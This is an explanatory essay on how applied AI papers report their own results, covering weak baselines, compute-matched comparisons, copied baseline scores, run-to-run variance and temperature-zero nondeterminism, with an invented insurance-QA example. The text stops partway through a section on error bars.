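# Self-reported performance in applied AI papers: weak baselines, single-run results and the reproducibility problem

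## How an applied paper produces and reports its own results

An applied paper reports research that uses a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT), or a larger system containing one, for a practical task such as repairing code or writing up clinical notes. Its main result is usually a table in which the authors' system scores higher than another system. These performance figures are called self-reported because the people who built the system also ran the test. In most cases they also chose the test, the system to compare against and which numbers to publish.

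Researchers in most fields report their own experiments, but in an applied AI paper the experiment compares the researchers' own method with its rivals, so they have a stake in the result. Such papers are common. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) counted 78 publications with language-model experiments among the roughly 425 at one large software engineering conference in 2024. They tried to repeat 18 studies from that conference and a related one, and fully reproduced none.

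### An invented example

The example paper below is invented, including its numbers, to illustrate the arithmetic.

A team builds a pipeline (a chain of processing steps around a language model) that answers questions about insurance policies. The team fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. It then runs the new pipeline and an earlier one, built on an older model, once each on 400 private test questions. The new pipeline gets 312 right (78%), and the earlier one gets 296 (74%). Three raters then compare 50 pairs of answers, and the majority prefers the new pipeline's answer in 29. The team releases neither its data nor its code.

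The team would probably describe this in an abstract as a four-point improvement confirmed by human evaluation. Every part of that description depends on choices they made earlier.

### From the task to the table

The work starts with a task and a test set, the collection of items used to measure the finished system. The system must not be exposed to those items beforehand. Some tasks have a public test set on which everyone competes. For a narrow commercial task, the authors often have to make one, so they collect the questions, throw out the ones they find unclear, and decide what counts as the correct answer. Readers can't see these choices in the final percentage. In the example paper, they also can't tell from the percentage whether the 400 questions resemble what people really ask about their policies, or whether any of the questions, or close copies, were in the model's training data.

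The authors then build the system. They choose a model, usually one made by somebody else. Over 70% of the articles that Angermeir and colleagues examined used OpenAI models, either as the main model or for comparison. The authors write prompts and may also add a search step or fine-tune the model. Any of these steps could explain a better score, but so could the underlying model, for which the authors deserve no credit. The new insurance pipeline has a newer model than the old one as well as the team's own work, so it is unclear how many of the four points came from that work.

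A baseline is the system that authors compare a new method with, and a score of 78% means little without one. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, distinguish three comparisons that a new method needs. In an ablation, the authors remove one component at a time to see whether the score drops. A simple-baseline comparison tests whether a much plainer model performs just as well. A state-of-the-art comparison sets the method against existing models of similar complexity. The paper also uses a trivial predictor as the bottom of the scale. This predictor learns nothing from the inputs and might, for example, always give the most common answer. Ellington and colleagues write about deep learning in the physical and life sciences, but their distinctions also apply fairly well to language-model applications. The example paper's only baseline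 is the older pipeline, so readers can't tell what the newer model would have scored with a plain prompt and no fine-tuning.

Both the new system and the older pipeline used as its baseline need tuning, that is, adjusting prompts and settings, ideally on items kept apart from the test set. Even well-intentioned authors may tune the baseline less, because they know their own system well and have every reason to try another variant when it disappoints, but no such reason when the baseline does.

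The next step is the run, one complete execution of training, inference (having the model produce its answers), or both, which ends in one score. A second run will often end in a different score. Programs that make random choices start them from a number called the seed, and changing the seed gives a different run. Language models add further variation, since the same model can return different text for the same query. Angermeir and colleagues list prompting style, hardware and temperature (a setting that controls randomness in the output) among the influences, but note that the size of each one's effect remains unclear. From a single run, the team can't tell whether the scores of 78 and 74 would stay four points apart, or even in the same order, in a second run or on another 400 questions.

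A program can mark a yes-or-no answer. For a paragraph on whether an insurance policy covers a flooded cellar, the authors have to decide whether a word-matching rule, a person or a second language model will judge it. Readers need to know who or what marked the 400 answers, and whether the marker knew which system had produced them.

Because automatic scores miss a good deal, authors often also ask people to rate some outputs. The authors recruit the raters, write the instructions and choose how many outputs to show. To judge the result in the example, readers need to know who the three raters were, how often they agreed with each other, and how different 29 out of 50 is from chance.

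By the time the authors write the table, the last step, they have usually seen more numbers than they print, including results from earlier versions of the system, other ways of scoring, and subsets of the questions on which it did better or worse. The insurance team may also have made other comparisons before it settled on these two percentages.

To answer such questions, an outsider would need the team's artifacts, meaning whatever another group requires to repeat the study, such as code, data, prompts, the exact model version and logs. The Association for Computing Machinery defines reproducibility as an independent group getting the same result with the original team's artifacts, and replicability as an independent group getting it with artifacts it developed itself. Angermeir and colleagues adopt these definitions and note that research communities have defined the two words in contradictory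 ways. They then mostly use the words interchangeably, partly because a study of a commercial model fits neither definition well once the provider has changed the model.

Under the computing association's definitions, nobody outside the team can reproduce the example paper, but somebody could try to replicate it with a new set of insurance questions. If the replication gave a different result, the new questions alone might explain the difference, so it would be hard to tell whether the original result had failed.

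### What reviewers check

The team may have made every decision itself before peer review, which is the first chance for outsiders to object. Reviewers do raise many objections. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gives a missing critical baseline as an example of a core issue that area chairs, who oversee groups of reviewers, should raise with authors. But the rules do not encourage reviewers to re-run the experiments.

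Reviewers at NeurIPS get at most nine pages of main text. Code and data go into supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not vet it for security, so it advises reviewers who run it to use an isolated environment. Authors must fill in a checklist that covers reproducibility among other things, but answering "no" to some of its questions is typically not a ground for rejection. Reviewers also rate their own confidence, and those who choose 3 out of 5, "fairly confident", declare that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details.

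Authors may also answer criticism with new results during the discussion period. They type these into a reply and cannot attach files, although they may send the area chair a link to code if a reviewer asks for it. The results that settle a reviewer's doubts are therefore generally self-reported, like the original ones.

An applied paper may go to a medical journal or a software engineering conference, where the rules differ, but reviewers' shortage of time is more general. The chairs of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, say in their 2027 submission policies that reviewers judge correctness and significance, and concede that correctness "can require a huge amount of work to verify". In the previous cycle, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each (ICLR, 2026). Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*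 that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of this work, nearly always unpaid. By contrast, Angermeir and colleagues had five researchers working on their attempt to repeat 18 studies, and built dedicated software for it. Even with enough time, a reviewer of the example paper would have nothing to run.

Review is therefore better at noticing what a paper lacks than at establishing whether a printed number would come out the same again.

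### Why the incentives favour a win

The ICLR chairs describe significance as a judgement of whether a finding is "new, unexpected, and important". NeurIPS asks reviewers to score originality and significance separately, alongside quality and clarity. These criteria are sensible, but they would have made the paper much harder to write for an insurance team whose new pipeline only matched the baseline's 74%. NeurIPS does accept papers whose main contribution is a negative result, but warns that it expects the bar for them to be high. Acceptance matters because, as the ICLR chairs also note, institutions use publication as a signal when they award jobs, tenure, grants and computing power.

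de Wynter (2024), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today’s LLM Research*, gives some idea of how authors respond. In 2,054 works about language models from 2020 to mid-2024, 57% of the articles contained a claim of state-of-the-art results, meaning the best performance so far. Only about a quarter of the articles with such a claim included statistical tests to support it, a lower share than among the rest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the labelling, and it was right about 92% of the time on average when de Wynter checked samples by hand, with wide variation between questions. The collection also leans towards heavily cited work and is by now a few years old. Still, errors of that size would not turn a quarter into a large majority. de Wynter blames several pressures at once: attention from the media and funders, the struggle to keep up with a fast field, and the ease with which a single prompt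 can now yield a result and a model can help write it up.

The NeurIPS handbook reminds area chairs that new approaches cannot be expected to match the best existing results at first. Researchers who re-run other people's work can submit it to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which is now an official NeurIPS track (*MLRC 2026*, 2026). The challenge accepted 16 papers for December 2026, while the NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 the year before, so there is far less credit available for checking results than for new work.

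The volume of submissions makes all of this worse, or at least harder to correct. According to the ICLR (2026) fact sheet, submissions to ICLR rose 68% from 2025 to 2026, from 11,603 to 19,525, while the number of reviewers rose 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674 (its reviewer count is somewhat higher than the retrospective's). For the 2027 edition, Hiemstra (2026) gives a round figure of 60,000 submissions and shares a screenshot of a post in which Denny Zhou wrote that ICLR 2027 had received more than all previous years combined. That figure is second-hand, but Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) also describes a surge. It reports authors' anger at rejections and the organisers' defence that an influx of poorly written AI-generated work made some culling necessary. Submissions surged even though ICLR had capped every author at 20 submissions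 and allowed only one paper from teams without a qualified reviewer.

Submissions have also grown at other venues. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about double the year before, according to Verma. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning handled over 24,000 submissions in 2026 with 17,000 reviewers. Journals, which publish many applied papers in medicine and the sciences, are under similar strain. Ellington and colleagues cite 3.1 million submissions to the publisher Springer Nature in 2025, over 30% more than in 2024.

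AI tools account for only part of this growth in submissions. The ICLR chairs think that much of it came before such tools could do substantial research work, and they blame competition for jobs as well as software that lets people produce "paper-shaped objects" they cannot verify. The NeurIPS chairs say that recruiting more widely to handle the volume brings in less experienced reviewers, and that some reviewers raised their scores only to end an argument with authors, then stayed silent or were critical in private. The growth suggests that a weak result now has a better chance of getting through review unexamined, though submission counts cannot show that the average result has become less reliable.

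### Faults without fraud

Careful people commit these faults in self-reported results without lying. Angermeir and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to criticise individual researchers, whose work they believe met what the field generally considers a high scientific standard. Fraud, by contrast, means inventing or altering data, or knowingly misreporting what happened. Conferences do also have to deal with plain misconduct. ICLR, for instance, investigated reports of collusion and threats during its 2026 review after someone leaked the names of authors and reviewers.

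The team could have reported every result in the example paper honestly without showing that it had built a better way of answering insurance questions. An auditor might count 312 correct answers for the new pipeline and 296 for the old one in the team's logs, exactly as reported, and find 29 majority votes in the raters' forms.

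## Weak and missing baselines

Besides the newer model and any extra tuning, the insurance team's four-point improvement could come from extra model calls, since the new pipeline may call the model several times per question where the old one called it once.

To credit a gain to a new method, a comparison has to hold everything else fixed: the base model, the training data, the tuning effort, the computation per question and the marking of the answers. The team could have separated the effect of the pipeline from that of the model by testing both pipelines on both models. It tested only the old pipeline on the old model (74%) and the new pipeline on the new model (78%). If the old pipeline would have scored 79% on the new model, the new pipeline made the results slightly worse, and nothing in the paper rules this out.

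The same care applies when researchers remove a component to measure its contribution. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) gives the example of removing the language model from a forecasting system while also changing the preprocessing or the tuning budget. This tests a different system and doesn't isolate what the language model contributed.

### How far a simple method gets

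The easiest comparison is with a trivial predictor, and authors often leave it out. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reviewed 121 papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference that proposed new prediction methods. Of these, 91% gave no score for an uninformed guess, while 55% compared the method with the state of the art. The sample predates today's language-model applications, but the omission matters just as much now. If "no" were the correct answer to 75% of the insurance questions, a score of 78% would be hardly better than always answering "no".

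A trivial predictor only gives the bottom of the scale. The more telling comparison is with a simple method that somebody might really use. Ellington and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call simple baseline strength, the share of the gap between the trivial predictor and the published method that a simple baseline closes:

simple baseline strength = (simple baseline − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor)

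A value of 0 means the simple baseline does no better than the trivial predictor, and a value of 1 means it matches the published method. The formula also works for error measures, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

Suppose someone with access to the 400 insurance questions calculates two more scores. Always giving the most common answer gets 200 right, or 50%. The same new model with a plain prompt, without the team's fine-tuning or extra steps, gets 308 right, or 77%. The strength of the plain prompt is then (77 − 50) / (78 − 50) = 27/28, or about 96%. The older pipeline, at 74%, has a strength of 24/28, or about 86%, so the team compared its system with the weaker of two available alternatives. Against the plain prompt, the system's improvement falls from four points to one, or four questions out of 400, and a second run could easily erase that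 difference.

The ratio depends heavily on the trivial predictor's score. The same plain prompt would have a strength of 7/8, or 88%, if the trivial predictor scored 70%, and 99% if it scored zero, though the prompt trails the published system by one point in both cases. Readers therefore need the scores of the trivial predictor, the plain prompt and the published system as well as the ratio.

A strength of 96% doesn't make the pipeline worthless. It might cost less to run, or point to the policy clause behind each answer. Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that matching a method's accuracy doesn't assess its interpretability or scientific insight. A new method can matter before it beats its baselines, which seems to me a good argument for publishing more methods that don't beat them. But other benefits don't support a claim of better accuracy, and a team that relies on one has to measure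 it.

### Baselines written by a language model

Simple methods have matched or beaten elaborate ones in several fields. Ellington and colleagues list cases including a 2023 study by Zeng and colleagues, in which one-layer linear models outperformed forecasters built on the Transformer (the network design behind language models) on nine datasets. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reproduced seven neural recommendation methods and found that simpler rules could often beat six of them. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven deep learning models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes, and none did better than simple baselines.

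In each case, somebody had to build the missing baseline by hand, which reviewers rarely have time to do. In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could build such baselines for reviewers. They assembled 36 prediction tasks from open-access papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Every paper introduced a deep learning method, for example to predict how well a compound dissolves or how tightly a drug binds to a protein. For each task, they reconstructed the inputs, the split between training and test data, and the metric.

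Ellington and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers. The model could write one script and run it once, for up to 30 minutes, on four processor cores, with no graphics chip, internet access or pretrained weights (the learned numbers inside an existing model). A separate program scored the predictions. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median.

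Across the 36 tasks, the median simple baseline strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. On 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method. Each task's result is the median of five attempts, so one lucky attempt can't explain it. Baseline strength was below 50% on six tasks. All six used raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates as inputs, which have no ready-made columns for a quick script to work with. However, the baselines did well on several other tasks with similar inputs.

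Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions because the script crashed, nearly always from an ordinary bug. The headline figures exclude these attempts. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but does not change the median. Sixteen tasks had at least one failed attempt, and three had two or fewer scored attempts.

In every attempt, the model read its task's documentation, which stated the published score it had to match in at least 23 of the 36 tasks. However, it had no access to the test answers, and Ellington and colleagues searched the scripts and found none that used the published score. With a single run, the model also had little chance to adjust its work towards that score.

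The model may still have seen the papers or datasets in training, but a side experiment on nine tasks gives some evidence that it did not mostly recall answers. Removing the paper's text lowered the median strength only from 0.88 to 0.82, but also removing the training data, while leaving the abstract and the test inputs, lowered it to 0.17. A model that mostly recalled answers should have done better without the data. On one task, predicting finger forces from neural recordings, the strength was 1.01 with the usual documentation and 0.15 without it. The documentation had specified a separate model for each person and direction of movement. Leaving out a single sentence of guidance can apparently make a strong baseline useless.

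Whether these baselines are simple is debatable. The prompt asked for "a reasonable baseline model", and only the time and hardware limits kept the model simple. Of the 157 scored scripts, 85 used gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and 47 used PyTorch, a neural-network library. The 95.5% therefore doesn't mean that fitting a straight line to the data would have done nearly as well as the published methods.

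The sample is also limited to studies with public data and prediction tasks with a clear numerical score. The study covers only one language model. Ellington and colleagues did not re-run the original methods, so they compared each baseline with a published number. For 13 tasks, the original authors had tested on several splits of the data, but the baseline ran on only one. The study provides little direct evidence about applications such as writing clinical notes, where the output is harder to score with a script.

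Still, it weakens a common defence of thin comparisons, that strong baselines take too many resources. On the nine tasks, giving the model five hours instead of 30 minutes raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.96, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the shorter runs already achieved most of the strength. For the insurance team, the plain-prompt baseline would have taken about 400 calls to a model it was already using.

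### Slow rivals in fluid dynamics

A good baseline is harder to produce when it takes specialist knowledge. For example, engineers model flowing air or water with partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change across space and time. Standard numerical methods solve these equations approximately on a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate solution. Many machine-learning papers claim that their methods solve the equations faster than the standard ones.

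McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked such claims against two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Authors often break it by timing their solver against the slow, highly accurate one that generated their training data, although the standard solver could also run faster at lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim point out that comparing at different accuracies could make a method appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. The second rule is to compare with an efficient method for the equation in question, because some standard methods are far slower than others.

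McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that used machine learning on fluid-related equations and compared its speed with a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed to outperform the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 made fair comparisons, and the other two were doubtful. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller improvements than the unfair ones.

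Two specialists made these judgements, giving authors the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They also produced stronger evidence by redoing ten of the comparisons with a better baseline. The new baseline ran at least a hundred times faster than the original in nine cases and beat the machine-learning solver in seven. One of the three exceptions was the most cited article in the review. Its comparison had broken the first rule, but its solver still beat the stronger baseline, so a claim that rests on a weak baseline can still be true. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for more complex problems.

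McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that choosing the right algorithm takes expertise, background knowledge and effort. A machine-learning group may not know that a much faster solver exists, which helps explain how so many weak comparisons got published. Readers still can't use those comparisons to decide whether to switch solvers.

### Equal compute

A language model will often score higher if it is given more running time, either to write a longer answer or to try several times and take a vote. A new method that makes nine model calls per question should therefore be compared with a baseline that also makes nine.

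Multi-agent debate is probably the best-studied case. Several copies of a model (or several different models) answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually over a few rounds. Papers have reported large gains over a single answer. The obvious baseline is self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is used.

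*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tests multi-agent debate against voting, using 23 open models. In the main comparison, three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the baseline was a vote over nine independent answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
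| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate gained between three and seven points over a single answer on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. It had no advantage over the vote, and on common-sense questions it lost by a statistically clear margin. The comparison even favored debate, which used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and took 1.6 times as long because agents have to read one another's text.

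Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three different models, and debate scored about one point lower on average than a vote among the same models. This suggests that debate's weak results are not just due to using copies of one model, whose answers may be too similar for debate to help. Debate did correct errors, overturning 64% of the wrong first-round majorities in the mixed teams, which may interest researchers in its own right, but voting did at least as well with the same number of answers. All the models were fairly small, because the strongest ones already score near the top of these benchmarks, so debate might do better with stronger models on harder problems.

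Researchers who set out to debunk a method can misconfigure it as easily as its inventors can misconfigure the baseline. In this study, a bug nearly biased the result against debate. Long debate transcripts overflowed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, without producing an error. Fixing the bug moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, explain why debate struggles when tokens are scarce. They assume that each agent has a fixed window of W tokens for both reading and reasoning. With n agents, a question of q tokens, messages of m tokens and a small overhead c, the room left for reasoning is

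g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

If the context window is 2,000 tokens, the question is 200 and each message is 300, an agent in a group of five that reads four messages has 600 tokens left for reasoning, ignoring overhead. A model answering alone has 1,800. The extra votes have to make up for that loss, and they help less than five independent opinions would because the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

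Across five open models, four tasks and 980 combinations of context window and group size, voting matched or beat debate 93% of the time. Debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5% of cases. The gap nearly vanished when the window was large, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate beat voting when each agent had a separate budget. An equal budget can mean the same number of answers, the same number of tokens or the same context window, and this choice can change which method wins. A team should probably match whatever its users will pay for, and report what that is.

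Other alternatives to debate use even less compute. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one model given room for a longer answer and told to check its work scored 66.7% on a hard multiple-choice test, using 619 tokens per question. Debate with the same model scored 60.7%, using 17,401. The paper describes the longer answer as comparable to debate or better across all models. That seems too favorable, because on a hard arithmetic test the same model scored 43.5% with the longer answer and 58.8% with debate. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate scored slightly higher than voting on average, with many individual wins and losses cancelling out. The 2026 results suggest that most of debate's reported gain comes from drawing more answers, though they don't show that debate never helps.

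Unequal budgets also appear in work that doesn't involve debate. The common measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A model with a 30% chance on each independent attempt solves the problem at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers give their newly trained model many attempts and the original model one or five. Part of the reported gain then comes from the extra attempts. The paper recommends using the same k for both models and plotting how each score rises with k.

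### Forecasting without the language model

Sometimes the right baseline is the proposed system with its computationally demanding part removed. From 2023, several groups built language models into systems that forecast time series, such as electricity use or road traffic. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) made three simplified versions of each of three such systems, which were built on the early models GPT-2 and LLaMA. One version had no language model. The other two replaced it with a single small layer or block of the kind used in language models, without any language training.

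Three systems were each compared with cut-down versions of themselves on 13 datasets, using two measures of error, which makes 26 comparisons per system. At least one cut-down version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for the first system, 22 for the second and 19 for the third. The cut-down versions also reduced training and running time by up to a factor of a thousand.

Each original was compared with three other versions, so if all four were equally good, the original would come first by chance in about six or seven of the 26 comparisons. The three originals came first in none, four and seven. In the third system at least, the language model seems to add nothing rather than do harm, which is still a problem given the difference in cost.

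Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reply to Tan and colleagues in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* that a simple method may not generalise. They argue that earlier tests were too small and mostly stayed within one kind of data. They trained models on 55 datasets at once and kept seven others only for testing. They compared a full GPT-2 that kept its language training, the same network with random starting values, and a version with no language model.

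In one of Qiu and colleagues' two designs, the version with language training had the lowest error on six of ten familiar datasets and six of seven new ones. In the other design, it had the lowest error on seven of ten and five of seven. The advantage is modest on familiar data and more convincing on new data, though seven datasets are not many. Qiu and colleagues also report beating three specialised forecasting models, but they used those models as released. The models had learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

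The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Tan and colleagues tested published systems under the conditions their authors had chosen and found that the language model did not help enough to justify using it, while Qiu and colleagues changed those conditions. An applied team can't determine from either study whether a language model will help with its own problem, but it can test its system without one, both on its existing data and on data from a new source.

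### Copied and mismeasured starting scores

Authors sometimes copy a rival method's score from the literature instead of running the method themselves. Király and colleagues accepted this as a reasonable substitute when the rival's code is hard to get. But test conditions differ between papers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compiled the settings behind published results on a mathematics test. The limit on answer length ranged from 3,000 tokens to 32,768, and the temperature from 0 to 0.7. A short limit can cut a model off before it reaches its answer. When Tu and colleagues re-scored one published model under common settings, its result fell by 8.7 points on one mathematics test and rose by 6.4 on another, so a copied score can favour either the new method or its rival.

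A baseline can be too low even when researchers measure it themselves. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards some of its answers, normally the correct ones. The natural baseline is the same model before training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers of this kind and found that most reported baseline scores well below the figures from the model's makers or from standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did under proper settings. They suspected ordinary causes, such as a poor prompt format, a program that failed to recognise correct answers, an unsuitable temperature or a short length limit. If so, training had partly taught the model to cope with the test format, which a better prompt could have done without any training.

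One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards raised its score on 500 competition problems by 21.4 points. The paper gave a starting score of 49.4%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, noted the discrepancy and added that some of the gain remains against the higher baseline. The trained model's score works out at 70.8%, 6.5 points above that baseline.

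That subtraction, however, makes the same mistake of comparing results from different test set-ups. If the better set-up would also have raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the original gain would remain. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without re-running the models, so they showed that the papers' evidence for a gain was weak but could not show that there was no gain.

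*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025), the Spurious Rewards team's reply to the criticism, adds experiments and reports that the team's findings held across several prompts. It also reports that using "lorem ipsum" placeholder text as a prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4% (presumably percentage points) over its default prompt, beating every established prompt the team tried, including the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues. I read this as supporting both sides. The training effect may well be real, but a meaningless prompt achieved nearly as much as training with random rewards, so the choice of baseline prompt matters a great deal.

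By 2026 researchers had narrowed the claim but not withdrawn it. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year still reports the 21.4-point gain, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. It attributes the effect to a quirk of the training algorithm that can amplify habits the model already has. Similar training often failed to help models from other families. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise link the conflicting conclusions about such surprising results to how well a model already fits the task.

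Hochlehnert and colleagues provide firmer evidence than any comparison of published numbers, because they ran the trained and untrained models in one framework and tuned the settings for each. Most models built by giving DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, extra reinforcement learning showed no meaningful improvement over it. These included the Open-RS models, despite their reported gains of 10 to 15%. DeepScaleR was an exception. Three methods that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B also produced real gains, raising its score on the 500 problems from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%.

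But Alibaba had also released its own instruction-tuned version of that model, further trained to follow requests, which scored 82.9%. The untrained model is the right baseline for a researcher studying what reinforcement learning does, but somebody choosing a model to use would want to know about the 82.9%. On a related Qwen model, the Open Reasoner Zero method did beat the instruction-tuned version, with 83.9% against 77.1%.

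## Single runs and unreported variance

Even with a fair baseline, the insurance team would have only one run of each pipeline on one set of 400 questions. Such a result hides variation, or noise, from several sources, and reducing the noise from one source often doesn't reduce it from another.

### Where the noise comes from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in a test score into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of questions. The 400 insurance questions stand in for everything customers might ask, and another 400, just as suitable, would have been slightly easier or harder. Prediction noise comes from the model's answers, since the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If each part is expressed as a variance (the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread), the two add up:

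total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Repeating a test on the same questions measures only prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if every rerun reproduced both scores exactly, the lead would mean very little, because the number of correct answers would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to the next.

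Training adds noise of its own because it depends on random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. In *Exploring Variation of Results from Different Experimental Conditions*, Popović, Arvan and colleagues (2023) ran a 2017 text-simplification system with 36 random seeds. Its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference text, ranged from 84.47 to 89.59. The system's developers had reported 84.51, and 87.50 for a variant with pretrained word representations. A different seed for the plain version could have erased that three-point gain. The system is old by the field's standards, and some of the spread comes from text generation, which the seed also affected.

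The size of the training seed's effect also depends on the test. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance would explain, and on a common-sense test fewer did. A team therefore has to measure the effect on its own task.

The computing set-up can also change a score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters with different graphics chips. Scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, differed by up to eight points, even though each score was an average over several seeds. Switching evaluation programs left one model at 26.6% and lowered another from 22.2% to 17.7%.

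Prompt wording is harder to classify. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored lower when the prompt lacked the chat format they were trained on. If the insurance team sells its pipeline with one fixed prompt, the wording is part of the product and its effect on the score is real. But if the team claims that its method is better in general, a gain that depends on one phrasing is as fragile as one that depends on a single seed.

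### Why temperature zero doesn't remove it

Teams often try to remove prediction noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and to use its chips efficiently it divides up the sums differently for large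 and small batches. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server, so an identical prompt can produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

Thinking Machines found that the same input can give different results in ordinary inference because traffic from other users changes the batch it is processed in. An identical batch gives identical results every time, so the variation does not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought.

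To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The company also rewrote the server's routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the new routines took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26. A team that rents a model through a provider's interface can't make this change itself. Identical output doesn't make a score more trustworthy, because slightly rewording a question might still change how a near-tie is settled.

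*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps), contains a natural experiment on variance between runs. Two of its configurations used the same coding model at temperature zero and differed only in a simulated user, who gave feedback after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have had the same results, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. If each flip was equally likely to go either way, most would cancel out, and the overall score would typically shift by only about one percentage point. Scores for single projects can vary much more because each has only about 20 tasks. In another pair of runs, one project's score fell from 60% to 25%.

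Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. This replaces randomness in the answers with larger differences between questions, which repeated runs cannot average out. Lowering the temperature can also hurt performance without making results more consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested a coding agent that solved 31.4% of its tasks at the recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 percentage point at both temperatures.

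### Error bars for the insurance result

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. For the share p of n independent questions that a system answers correctly, Miller gives

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

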